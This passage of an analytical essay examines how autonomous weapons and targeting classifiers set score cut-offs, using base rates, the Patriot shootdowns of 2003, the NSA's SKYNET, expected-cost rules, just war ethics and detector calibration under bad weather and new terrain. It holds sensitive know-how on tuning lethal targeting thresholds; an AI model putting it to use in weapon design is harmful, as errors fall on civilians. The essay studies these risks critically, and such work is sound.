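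Limiting the search area raises precision if the users have some idea where the targets are. Trumbull describes, for example, a weapon that searches 100 square miles for tanks for 24 hours. Suppose an area of that size contains the 10 guns and 9,990 non-targets from the worked example, with the non-targets spread evenly and all the guns in one tenth of the area. At a cut-off of 3, searching the whole area gives a precision of 27%. Searching only the tenth that contains the guns reduces the non-targets to 999 and raises precision to 79%, with no loss of hits.

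If the guns are spread as evenly as the non-targets, the smaller area contains one gun and 999 non-targets, and precision stays at 27%. The limit reduces expected false positives from 13 to 1.3, but it also reduces expected hits from 5 to 0.5.

Time limits work in a similar way when non-targets keep arriving. Suppose the 10 guns stay where they are while 400 civilian vehicles an hour drive through the area, and the weapon examines each object once. At a cut-off of 3, precision is 90% if the search lasts one hour and 28% if it lasts 24 hours. A short search also gives the guns less time to move from where the users last saw them.

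Limiting the number of weapons doesn't change the precision, but it caps the damage. Ten single-use munitions can make at most ten wrongful attacks. Scharre warns that an autonomous weapon that fails might keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and that other weapons of the same type might fail in the same way at the same time. He measures the potential damage by the harm a weapon could do in its surroundings before a person can correct it.

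### When the enemy hides or withdraws

The base rate can fall during a mission even if the weapon does not change. Suppose the guns start to leave an area that also contains 990 non-targets, while the cut-off stays at 3.

| Guns still in the area | Expected hits | Expected false positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1.3 | 79% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 65% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 27% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 0% |

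Camouflage also lowers precision, because it leaves fewer guns among the objects that the software examines. Successful attacks lower it too, because each gun destroyed makes the remaining guns rarer.

If all the guns are gone before a loitering munition arrives, any match will be false. If the munition looks once at each of the 990 non-targets, there is a 74% chance that at least one will reach the cut-off of 3. A munition that dives at its first match would therefore probably attack a non-target, even though its test results have not changed.

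Trumbull notes that such a munition may not strike until hours or days after someone activates it, potentially miles from where it started. Its users may not learn in the meantime that the enemy has withdrawn. They could set an expiry time, or have the cut-off rise as their information about the enemy gets older, but both precautions would let some real targets go.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

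The Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries fired on two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. The system misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Army Research Laboratory).

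By Hawley's count, US batteries made 11 engagements, of which nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles and two were against the two friendly aircraft. Precision was 82%, and the army considered the remaining 18% unacceptable. The Tornado was the only object these batteries engaged as an anti-radiation missile, so precision for that class of target was zero.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot units had nine enemy ballistic missiles to engage in 30 days, amid some 41,000 coalition flights. It called this "a 4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio". Because there were about 60 units, they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The Board concluded that even very unlikely failures could lead to shootdowns.

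Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a false positive rate of about 0.005% per flight. If only nine friendly aircraft had flown, one for each missile, the chance of a shootdown at that rate would have been less than one in 2,000. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two events, and because some flights will have passed several batteries while others passed none.

Rarity was one of several causes. The Defense Science Board describes a complex chain of failures and says there was often too little data to establish exact causes. The electronic system that aircraft use to identify themselves as friendly performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had already shown that the Patriot could misclassify aircraft and missiles, but developers did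 not fully fix the problem and operator training did not cover it.

The way the Patriot operated was also designed for a different base rate. The system was largely automatic, and operators learned to trust its software. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but thought it poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, repairing the identification system and creating safe return corridors for aircraft. A corridor where batteries hold fire works like Trumbull's exclusion zones, because it removes friendly aircraft from the objects a battery might attack.

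Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went further in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, arguing that there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane because Iraq's air force was not flying. The base rate of enemy aircraft was effectively zero, so any aircraft identified as an enemy would have been a false positive. But a rule against firing at aeroplanes might not have saved these two aircraft, because the software had classified them as missiles.

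### SKYNET

SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) project that searched mobile-phone data from Pakistan for couriers working for al-Qaeda's leaders. It applied no force. The NSA's slides, *SKYNET* (2015), describe it as a way to find people who use their phones as known couriers do. The slides date from June 2012 and were among the documents Edward Snowden leaked to journalists.

The NSA held out each of seven known couriers in turn, trained the classifier on the other six and on other Pakistani phone users, and checked whether the classifier could find the seventh. It used 100,000 randomly chosen "selectors", or phone identifiers, and assumed none belonged to a target. With the cut-off set to miss half the couriers, the false positive rate was 0.18%. After the NSA added training examples from intelligence reports that mentioned couriers, the false positive rate fell to 0.008% at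 the same miss rate.

The agency then ran its classifiers on about 55 million selectors. Critics applied the 0.18% rate to this number and got about 99,000 false positives. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* and Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) both report the calculation, which comes from an Ars Technica investigation. The lower rate of 0.008% gives 4,400.

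Precision also depends on the number of couriers, which nobody outside the agency knows and the agency may not have known either. If there were 100, SKYNET would have found 50 of them:

| False positive rate | Couriers found | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 50 | 99,000 | 0.05% |
| 0.008% | 50 | 4,400 | 1.1% |

If there were 1,000 couriers, they would make up about 0.5% of the people flagged at the higher false positive rate and 10% at the lower one. Even with an extremely low false positive rate, the agency could have produced a list on which nearly everyone was innocent.

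#### Objections to the calculation

The 99,000 figure uses the worse of the two rates in the slides. It also assumes that the NSA would act on every selector above the test's cut-off, whereas the slides concentrate on the highest scores. The NSA found that 21 of the top 500 selectors and 6 of the top 100 were already "tasked", or marked for surveillance. It would have expected 0.64 and 0.13 by chance. SKYNET was therefore much better than guessing, but these numbers don't give its precision. The other 94 selectors in the top 100 might have belonged to unknown couriers or innocent people, and the people already marked for surveillance were not necessarily couriers.

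The highest-scoring selector among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied to The Intercept (2015). He said his work required him to interview key people in the region, and a reporter who does this may well travel and telephone like a courier.

The error rates are uncertain because they rest on few cases. With only seven couriers in the sample, each one found or missed changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points, and a false positive rate of 0.008% among 100,000 selectors amounts to eight selectors. Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group told Ars Technica, as Popular Science reports, that there were very few known terrorists with which to train and test the model. He also said the results would be worthless if the NSA had trained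 and tested on the same records. The slides indicate that the NSA held out each courier for testing, which would avoid that problem for the couriers, but the sample is still small. The number of selectors may also exceed the number of people, since one person can use several phones.

The most important doubt is about how the NSA used the scores. A false positive in SKYNET leads to a wrongful attack only if someone uses force because of it. Popular Science points out that US drone strikes had killed 3,994 people in Pakistan since 2004, so the government was evidently not attacking every match. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* reports that Martin Robbins of The Guardian questioned whether and how the programme's output was used in targeting decisions. According to the article, such analysis was more likely one of several sources for analysts,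 drone operators and commanders. It argues that selecting targets from SKYNET alone would have raised nearly the same legal concerns as an autonomous weapon.

Zaidan sued the US government, claiming that SKYNET had led to his inclusion on a "kill list". In 2018 a federal judge found that he had not plausibly alleged this and called it "mere speculation presented as a fact", according to Courthouse News. She was ruling on whether his complaint contained enough to proceed, and did not establish how the NSA used the scores. The agency declined to explain this when journalists asked, Dawn reports.

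## Deriving a cut-off from the harm of each error

The score curves and the base rate give the number of wrongful attacks and escaped guns at each cut-off, but not how many escaped guns are as bad as one wrongful attack. Once someone decides that number, the best cut-off can be calculated.

### The rule of expected cost

Suppose an object has a probability p of being a target. If the weapon attacks, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, at a cost of C_FP, the cost of a false positive. If it holds fire, it makes a mistake with probability p, at a cost of C_FN, the cost of a false negative. On average, attacking costs (1 − p) × C_FP and holding fire costs p × C_FN. Attacking has the lower expected cost when

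p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for classifiers in general. Doubling the harm assigned to each error does not change the cut-off, so users only need to know how many times worse a false positive is than a false negative.

| Cost ratio | Probability required for an attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |
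| 99 | 99% |

The table can also be read in reverse, from a cut-off to the relative harm it implies. Anyone who sets a weapon to attack at a probability of 95% or more acts as if one wrongful attack were as bad as letting 19 targets go.

Under this rule, it can be right to treat an object as a non-target when it is probably a target. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. If a wrongful attack is nine times as harmful as a missed gun, a weapon should not attack a vehicle that is 80% likely to be a gun. Counting the harm of a missed gun as 1, the average harm is 1.8 from attacking the vehicle and 0.8 from not attacking it.

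A developer who never weighs the harm of each error still sets a ratio between them. Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms aim for the highest accuracy and so implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. The machine learning library scikit-learn also defaults to 0.5, which its guide *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* calls "most likely not optimal". Using this default in a weapon would imply that killing a lorry driver is no worse than missing a gun.

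### What the two costs contain

The harm from an error need not be financial. Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness, and for a weapon the harms would mainly be deaths, injuries and military losses.

C_FP is how much worse it is to attack a non-target than to leave it alone, and C_FN is how much worse it is to leave a target alone than to attack it. Harm from a correct attack therefore reduces C_FN. If destroying a gun would also kill the family in the farmhouse next to it, and that harm outweighs the gain from destroying the gun, C_FN is negative and the weapon should hold fire even when the target's identification is certain.

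Elkan warns that people easily measure costs from different starting points. A planner who expects a gun to kill three soldiers might enter three deaths as the cost of missing it and three lives saved as the benefit of destroying it. The two entries differ by six lives, although only three are at stake. Elkan recommends measuring every outcome from the situation before the decision.

The harm of an error can also differ from one object to the next, just as the loss from approving a fraudulent card payment depends on the amount. A wrongful attack on a full bus is far worse than one on an empty excavator. If a wrongful attack on a lone driver is 9 times as bad as missing a gun, and one on a full bus is 40 times as bad as that, the required probability that the object is a gun rises from 90% to 99.7%. The software cannot tell which kind of non-target it may be mistaking for a gun, so users would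 have to estimate the average harm from what is likely to be in the area at that hour.

### Converting the rule to a score

In the worked example, non-targets score 0 on average and targets 3. The rule then gives this cut-off, where ln is the natural logarithm:

c = 1.5 + [ln(cost ratio) + ln(non-targets per target)] / 3

If a false positive does 9 times as much harm as a false negative and the base rate is 1%, there are 99 non-targets per target. The logarithms of 9 and 99 are 2.2 and 4.6, and the cut-off is about 3.8. With a base rate of 50%, there is one non-target per target, so the second logarithm is 0 and the cut-off is about 2.2. Douer and Meyer give an equivalent formula for an autonomous weapon, with d′ in place of 3.

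| Cost ratio | Cut-off at a base rate of 50% | Targets found | Cut-off at a base rate of 1% | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 93% | 3.03 | 49% |
| 3 | 1.87 | 87% | 3.40 | 35% |
| 9 | 2.23 | 78% | 3.76 | 22% |
| 19 | 2.48 | 70% | 4.01 | 16% |
| 99 | 3.03 | 49% | 4.56 | 6% |

Users do not need a precise ratio of false-positive harm to false-negative harm, because doubling the ratio raises the cut-off by only 0.23, whatever its starting value. When targets are rare, halving their base rate raises the cut-off by almost the same amount.

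#### The probability at the cut-off and the precision above it

If a false positive is judged nine times as harmful as a false negative, an object that scores exactly at the cut-off has a 90% chance of being a target. Precision, the share of attacked objects that are targets, is 96% when targets make up 1% of all objects and 98% when they make up 50%.

A commander who confuses the share of attacks that hit real targets with the chance that an object at the cut-off is a real target will set the cut-off too low. Suppose nine out of ten attacks must hit real targets, and 1% of the objects are guns. A cut-off of 3.35 achieves this and finds 36% of the guns. But an object that scores exactly 3.35 has only a 72% chance of being a gun, so attacking it makes sense only if a wrongful attack is no more than 2.6 times as bad as a missed gun.

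#### Cost ratios implied by a cut-off

The ratio of harms implied by a cut-off also depends on the base rate. Where half the objects are guns, a cut-off of 2 implies that a wrongful attack is 4.5 times as bad as a missed gun. Where one object in 100 is a gun, the same cut-off implies that a missed gun is 22 times as bad as a wrongful attack. Users who move the weapon from one place to the other without changing the cut-off have switched which error they treat as worse, perhaps without noticing.

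Douer and Meyer write that the payoffs can assign a very high cost to mistaking a civilian for a target. But in their numerical example the ratio is 2/3, so the weapon should attack anything with at least a 40% chance of being a target. They use the number to demonstrate a measure of human responsibility, not to recommend it, but such a parameter can look innocuous among the others in a model.

If the classifier reports probabilities instead of raw scores, users may first have to correct them for the local base rate, using a formula that Elkan proves. Suppose a classifier was trained on images of which half showed guns, and it gives a vehicle a 90% probability of being a gun. Where only one object in 100 is a gun, and nothing else has changed, the corrected probability is about 8%.

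### Other ways to choose the cut-off

Some rules set a cut-off without a ratio between the harms of the two errors, or without an estimate of the base rate. The Neyman-Pearson approach caps the false positive rate, and another rule caps the expected number of wrongful engagements per mission. Neither needs the harm ratio. The minimax rule chooses the cut-off with the lowest expected harm under the least favourable base rate, so it needs the harm ratio but no estimate of the base rate.

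The table applies each rule to 10 guns among 1,000 objects, assuming that the weapon attacks everything at or above the cut-off.

| Rule | Cut-off | Guns attacked | Wrongful attacks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost, with a cost ratio of 9 | 3.76 | 2.2 | 0.08 | 96% |
| False positive rate of at most 0.1% | 3.09 | 4.6 | 1 | 82% |
| At most 0.1 wrongful attacks expected per mission | 3.72 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 96% |
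| Minimax, with a cost ratio of 9 | 2.07 | 8.2 | 19 | 30% |

A cap on the false positive rate is easy to test because it does not depend on the number of targets, but for the same reason it gives civilian objects the least weight where they are most common. A cap of 0.1% gives a cut-off of 3.09 everywhere. Where half the objects are guns, that cut-off implies that a wrongful attack is 118 times as bad as a missed gun. Where one in 100 is a gun, the implied figure falls to about 1.2. Where one in 1,000 is a gun, the cut-off implies that a missed gun is more than eight times as bad as a wrongful attack.

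Under a cap on wrongful engagements per mission, the cut-off rises with the number of non-targets. If the weapon examines 9,990 of them instead of 990, the same cap of 0.1 raises the cut-off from 3.72 to 4.26, and the share of guns found drops from 24% to 10%. Users have to estimate how many non-targets the weapon will meet and decide whether the cap applies to one munition or to a whole campaign, since 100 missions with 0.1 wrongful engagements each would produce ten.

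Researchers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology studied rules of this kind for munitions that search an area on their own. In *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles*, Kish (2005) set a limit on attacks against false targets and calculated how the sensor threshold and search speed should vary during a mission. Varying them made the system more effective than keeping them constant. Kish also plotted how the results depended on the limit, so that decision makers could see the range of choices.

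These calculations need an estimate of how common false targets are. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, takes this estimate from "readily available battlespace intelligence". Such intelligence may cover enemy vehicles, but it is less clear that it counts the tractors and excavators that could be mistaken for them.

Minimax gives by far the most wrongful attacks in the table, even though it sounds cautious. Its worst case can be a place where nearly everything is a target, so it sets a low cut-off to avoid misses. If users know that at most one object in 20 is a gun, they can restrict the worst case to that range, and the cut-off rises to 3.2. A rule that considered only the worst single outcome, such as an attack on a full bus, however unlikely, would never let the weapon fire.

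### A ship under missile attack and a patrol over a town

A ship's crew has only a few seconds to respond to an incoming missile. If the defence gun doesn't fire at it, many of them may die, whereas firing at a decoy or a flock of birds wastes some ammunition. If failing to fire at a missile is 99 times as bad as firing at something harmless, the gun should fire at anything with more than a 1% chance of being a missile. Suppose half the approaching objects are missiles and the classifier is as good as the one in the worked example. The cut-off on the classifier's score is then about 0, and the gun fires at 99.9% of the missiles and about half of everything else.

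This works only if the other objects are harmless to hit. Suppose instead that the approaching object might be an airliner with 200 people on board, and that a missile would kill 20 of the defending crew on average. If every death counts equally, shooting down an airliner is 10 times as harmful as failing to stop a missile, so the probability that the object is a missile must be at least 91% to justify firing.

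The harm from a miss also depends on whether a later layer of defence can stop the threat. Weiner and Rocklin, in *Discrimination Performance Requirements*, a study of ballistic missile defence, call missed threats "leakage" and consider defences with more than one layer. If an inner layer stops 90% of the threats the outer layer misses, each miss by the outer layer does, on average, a tenth of the damage it otherwise would, so the outer layer can use a stricter cut-off.

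For a weapon that patrols over a town, the harms of the two errors are nearly reversed. A wrongful attack may kill a family in a car, while a gun that escapes may be found again the next day. If a wrongful attack counts as 99 times as harmful as a missed gun, and one object in 1,000 is a gun, the cut-off is 5.3 and the weapon finds only 1% of the guns, so it is hardly worth launching. Its users would need a better classifier, a smaller area with a higher share of guns, or other evidence about each object.

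Doubtful cases should therefore be handled differently depending on which error does more harm. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the expected-cost rule to computer-security alerts. Its software also escalates highly uncertain alerts that fall slightly below the threshold, because a missed intrusion is worse than an unnecessary check. If a weapon over a town used the same rule, it would attack in uncertain cases when it should hold fire.

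### When the weapon can wait and look again

The expected-cost rule compares attacking now with never attacking the object. Often the weapon can also wait, and then a probability above the threshold is not enough to show that attacking now is the best choice.

Suppose a vehicle has a 92% chance of being a gun, and a mistaken attack is 9 times as harmful as a missed gun. The threshold is then 90%, so the rule favours an attack. If the harm of a missed gun is 1, the expected harm of attacking is 0.08 × 9, or 0.72. Now suppose the weapon can take a second look with the same classifier, and the errors on the two looks are independent, though with one camera they seldom are. If it then attacks only when the combined evidence is strong enough, the expected harm falls to 0.11. Waiting for the second look is still better than attacking at once, even if the gun has a 70% chance of escaping in the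 meantime.

*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives a simpler method for robots that can defer a decision to a fallback procedure. The robot's operators must set a penalty for errors and a fixed penalty for each deferral, then look for the threshold with the lowest total penalty. When the penalty for an error was half the penalty for a deferral, the best policy was to act every time, but when it was 20 times the deferral penalty, the robot deferred often.

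For the gun, assigning a fixed harm of 0.2 to waiting would raise the required probability from 90% to about 98%, because the expected harm of an attack would then have to be below 0.2. The method does not model failures of the fallback, so this figure assumes that the fallback is always right.

#### Single-use munitions

When a munition destroys itself in the attack, each attack uses up a searcher, as Jacques points out in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*. This is a further reason to wait, because a munition that hits a tractor cannot hit a gun ten minutes later.

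Let v be the value of continuing the search, as a share of the value of destroying one gun, and let r be the cost of the harm from a wrongful attack on the same scale. The munition should attack only if

p > (r + v) / (r + 1)

With r = 9, the required probability is 95% while v is 0.5 and falls to 90% at the end of the flight, when v is 0. If the designers ignored harm to civilians and set r to 0, the required probability would equal v. It would start at 50% and fall to zero as the fuel ran out, at which point the munition would dive at anything. A threshold schedule that maximises hits therefore needs either a penalty for wrongful attacks or a limit on their number.

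#### The Razzo family's homes

On 21 September 2015, coalition airstrikes destroyed two homes in Mosul, Iraq, and killed four members of the Razzo family. People chose the target from intelligence reports and drone video, without a confidence score, but they faced the same choice between striking and looking again. The legal scholar Adil Haque examines the coalition's partly redacted report in his Just Security article, *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*.

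According to the intelligence, the Islamic State group was using a building next to the homes. Drones watched for a total of 95 minutes over three days. Their video showed unarmed men opening a gate for vehicles, which the coalition took as a sign of "access control". Haque found no suggestion in the report that troops were in danger, that fighters were about to escape or that the drones were needed elsewhere. The buildings had also stood for weeks without any notable military disadvantage. On these facts, waiting would have done very little harm.

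But more video of the same kind would not have helped. Haque points out that evidence equally consistent with military and civilian use does not help an attacker verify the target. Such evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, so under Bayes' rule it leaves the odds unchanged. Another look is worth the delay only if it could reveal behavior that distinguishes families from fighters.

### Whether the two errors belong on one scale

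Many moral philosophers reject the idea that a civilian's death and an enemy's escape can be measured on a single scale. Thomas Hurka explains in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) that traditional just war theory can forbid a tactic that targets civilians even if it would have the best outcome.

This prohibition does not quite fit a false positive, because the attacker does not intend to kill a civilian, although they do intend to kill the person in view, who may be one. The dispute is about how sure the attacker must be that the person is not a civilian, and whether the benefits of attacking can lower that standard.

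#### Haque's minimum standard

In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) objects to what he calls the "Balancing Approach", under which the required certainty varies with the military and humanitarian stakes. He argues that in a wide range of situations it would permit soldiers to intentionally kill people who are probably civilians.

The expected-cost rule can favour shooting someone who is probably innocent. Suppose a car approaches a checkpoint, and there is a 10% chance that the driver is a suicide bomber who would kill 20 soldiers and a 90% chance that the driver is innocent. If every death counts equally, the rule favours shooting when the chance of an attack is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. The 10% chance is above that cut-off, so the rule favours shooting the driver.

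According to Haque, this ignores two moral differences: killing is worse than letting die, and killing civilians intentionally is worse than killing them unintentionally. His alternative has two parts:

- A soldier may not intentionally kill someone without reasonably believing that the person is a combatant. No benefit lowers this minimum.
- Above the minimum, the required certainty rises and falls with the costs of error, but killing weighs more than letting die. Killing a selected individual who poses no immediate threat nearly always requires conclusive reason to believe that he is a combatant.

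The expected-cost rule can give extra weight to killing. If users count a death they cause as three times as bad as one they fail to prevent, a cost ratio of 1 becomes 3 and the required probability rises from 50% to 75%. The rule cannot guarantee a minimum required probability, because the requirement will fall below any minimum if missing a target is counted as harmful enough. Designers would have to program the minimum separately, so that the weapon never attacks below it.

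Haque's view puts soldiers at greater risk. If the soldiers at the checkpoint hold fire and do nothing else, two of them die on average, compared with 0.9 innocent drivers if they shoot. He accepts that soldiers must take whatever risk is necessary to reach the required certainty, for instance by stopping the car further away, and must otherwise hold their fire. The risk to soldiers is a weaker objection to his view when the weapon is unmanned, because it can move closer without risking its operator, though the target may still endanger soldiers elsewhere.

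#### His critics

Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, argues that relying on beliefs causes conceptual and practical problems. She would replace reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the person is more likely than not to be a combatant. The problem with relying on beliefs is plain for an autonomous weapon, which can attack a particular vehicle without anyone holding a belief about it. In the Just Security article, Haque himself ties the minimum to "a clear preponderance of reliable evidence".

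The deeper disagreement is about what happens above the minimum, where Ferzan thinks that adding the difference between killing and letting die counts it twice. She also thinks that, even if it does not, the difference matters little when soldiers are protecting comrades to whom they owe special duties.

The two positions differ greatly in practice. If a probability just above 50% were enough to justify an attack, the weapon in the worked example would use a cut-off of 3.03 at a base rate of 1%. It would find about half the guns, and a fifth of its attacks would be wrongful. Under Haque's standard of conclusive reason, the same weapon could hardly attack anything.

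In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) object to treating certainty as a single threshold. They argue that this neither reflects how militaries choose targets nor puts the balance between competing considerations into practice. A weapon still needs a numerical cut-off each time it evaluates a score, but the cut-off could vary with the place, the time of day and the type of target. The expected-cost rule varies it in this way, provided that someone has specified the harm of each error for each situation.

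#### Refusing to state a ratio

Every cut-off implies a cost ratio, but someone who refuses to state that ratio is not always hiding it. A person may require 90% certainty because killing someone on weaker evidence would wrong that person, without believing that killing one civilian is as bad as letting nine guns escape. If an escaped gun could kill a hundred people instead of ten, someone who weighs costs would accept less certainty, while someone who holds a fixed standard would still require 90%.

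Other people can still calculate the consequences of the fixed standard. A certain number of targets escape for each non-target spared, and the same cut-off applies to a car with one driver and a bus with forty passengers unless somebody adjusts it. Refusing to state the ratio changes the reason for the cut-off but not its results, and it makes it harder for others to object.

Developers can state a ratio without claiming to know the right one. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of software that routes donated kidneys, tests its policy at seven ratios fixed in advance. They range from treating a false positive as ten times as bad as a false negative to treating it as one ninth as bad. The main results use a ratio of 2, and readers who disagree with it can look up the results for another. A weapon's developers could likewise report wrongful attacks and missed targets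 at several ratios.

A published ratio would not settle whose judgement of the harms should count. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues argue in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that tolerable risk depends partly on a community's values and goals, and that a forum of the groups concerned should decide it. They concede that it is hard to say who belongs to that community internationally. When a weapon is used over a town, false positives mostly harm the residents and false negatives mostly harm the attacker's own soldiers, so the two groups would probably choose very different ratios.

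## Whether scores and tested error rates hold in the field

The cut-offs calculated so far assume that someone knows how often targets and non-targets reach each score. Developers have to estimate this from test data, and the estimate can mislead users in the field for three reasons:

- The score is miscalibrated. The software gives vehicles a score of 0.90, but only 75 in 100 of them are guns.
- The field differs from the test data. Developers tested the software over dry summer fields, and the weapon flies over snow.
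- The object matches the profile but is not a lawful target. The vehicle really is a self-propelled gun, but its crew is surrendering.

Developers can often correct a miscalibrated score with a simple formula. If they tested the system without snow, they need to test it again for use in snow. A score based on the shape of a gun cannot show that its crew has surrendered.

### Comparing scores with outcomes

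A score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of image detectors moved from one setting to another, gives the example of detections that score 0.8 and are correct about 80% of the time.

To check calibration, testers group objects by score and count the real targets in each group. The table shows an invented result for 1,000 objects with scores of 0.5 or higher.

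| Score | Objects | Average score | Real targets | Share of targets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 100 | 0.55 | 53 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 100 | 0.65 | 58 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 100 | 0.75 | 63 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 200 | 0.85 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 0.90–1.00 | 500 | 0.95 | 405 | 0.81 | 0.14 |

This classifier is overconfident, because the average score in every row is higher than the share of targets. Researchers usually summarise the gaps in one number, the expected calibration error. They multiply each gap by the share of all objects in that row and add up the results:

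0.1 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.07 + 0.1 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.12

The scores are therefore off by 12 percentage points on average. But a weapon uses only one cut-off, and the error there can be much larger than the average. Suppose the cut-off is 0.99, only 10 of the 1,000 objects score that high, and half of those are targets. The gap between the score and the actual share of targets is 0.49, but it adds only 0.005 to the calibration error.

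### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

Neural networks tend to be overconfident because of how developers train them. The usual training procedure penalises a network by the negative logarithm of the score it assigns to the correct answer. The penalty is 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 0.01 for a score of 0.99, and it never reaches zero. Even when the network classifies nearly all training images correctly, further training can reduce the penalty by raising its scores for the correct answers closer to 1.

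A large network can reach high confidence scores on its training images by fitting their peculiarities. These scores are justified, because nearly all its answers on those images are correct. On new images the network makes more mistakes, but its scores remain almost as high.

Temperature scaling corrects this after training. A network that separates targets from non-targets computes a number z, which can be positive or negative, and converts it into a score with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Temperature scaling divides z by a constant T, the temperature, before the conversion. If T is greater than 1, all scores move towards 0.5. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest penalty on a separate validation set of images.

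A T of 2 works well for the classifier in the table. It lowers a score of 0.95 to 0.81, 0.85 to 0.70 and 0.75 to 0.63, and reduces the calibration error to below 0.01.

The correction changes what each score means, but it keeps the scores in the same order, so the ROC curve stays the same. A vehicle with an uncorrected score of 0.90 has a 75% chance of being a gun. Users who consider a wrongful attack nine times as bad as a missed gun want a probability of at least 90%. If they set the cut-off at an uncorrected 0.90, they are acting as if a wrongful attack were only three times as bad. They need an uncorrected cut-off of about 0.988.

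*Generalization Under Scrutiny* notes that temperature scaling assumes the validation images come from the same distribution as the images the detector will later process. If developers set the scaling temperature using images from clear days, it may be wrong for images taken in fog.

### Calibration in bad weather and at night

Much of the recent evidence comes from research on self-driving cars. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images from the driving dataset BDD100K, then tested them on images of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset, ACDC.

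| Detector | Calibration error, clear | Highest calibration error, other conditions | Loss of average precision at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.015 (snow) | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.017 (snow) | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 (fog) | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.20 | 0.28 (rain) | 50% |
| DETR | 0.44 | 0.58 (night) | 63% |

Faster R-CNN and DETR were poorly calibrated on clear days, and their calibration was worse in every other condition. The three YOLO detectors stayed well calibrated, but their average precision still fell by more than half at night, so good calibration doesn't show that a detector still works. Losses at night were particularly large for trucks, at 73% to 91%, although the night images contained only 22 of them. The change of dataset may also explain part of the losses, because the datasets differed in more than weather.

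The YOLO detectors' low calibration errors also call for some caution. Detectors can produce many boxes with scores near zero, nearly all of them wrong. These boxes count as well calibrated and can outweigh the few near the cut-off when the calibration error is calculated. In Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, another YOLO detector produced about 150 boxes per image when the minimum score was 0.001.

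Taylor and colleagues trained a second model to turn the detector's output into probabilities. Its calibration error on BDD100K validation images was only 0.11 percentage points. They also checked the boxes near particular cut-offs and found that in fog, 17% of the boxes to which the model gave a probability of about 9% contained real objects, so the model was underconfident at that level.

*Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) reports the opposite error. Several models that classify the contents of satellite images tended to be overconfident in cloudy areas. Users therefore cannot assume that raising the cut-off by a fixed amount will compensate for bad weather. They need measurements from their own detector in that weather.

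### New terrain and new sensors

A classifier may also learn features of the place where its training images were taken. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this with MSTAR, a standard set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. A modern network identified 99% of the vehicles. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained the network again. It still gave the right answer 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, because the ground around each vehicle indicated its type.

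A newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, contains radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of terrain. After training on images from sandstone and bare soil, the network identified 96.8% of vehicles in new images of the same terrain, but 22.8% around factories, in towns and in woodland. The background caused some of these errors, but when Shaya hid it in training and testing, accuracy in the new terrain rose only to 30.8%.

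Accuracy also fell as the radar's viewing angle differed more from those in the training data, averaging 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away.

In Shaya's single-author preprint, the network had to choose a type for every vehicle, with no cut-off and no option to reject the object, so the results are not false positive rates. They do show that accuracy can be four times as high on test images from the training terrain as in new terrain.

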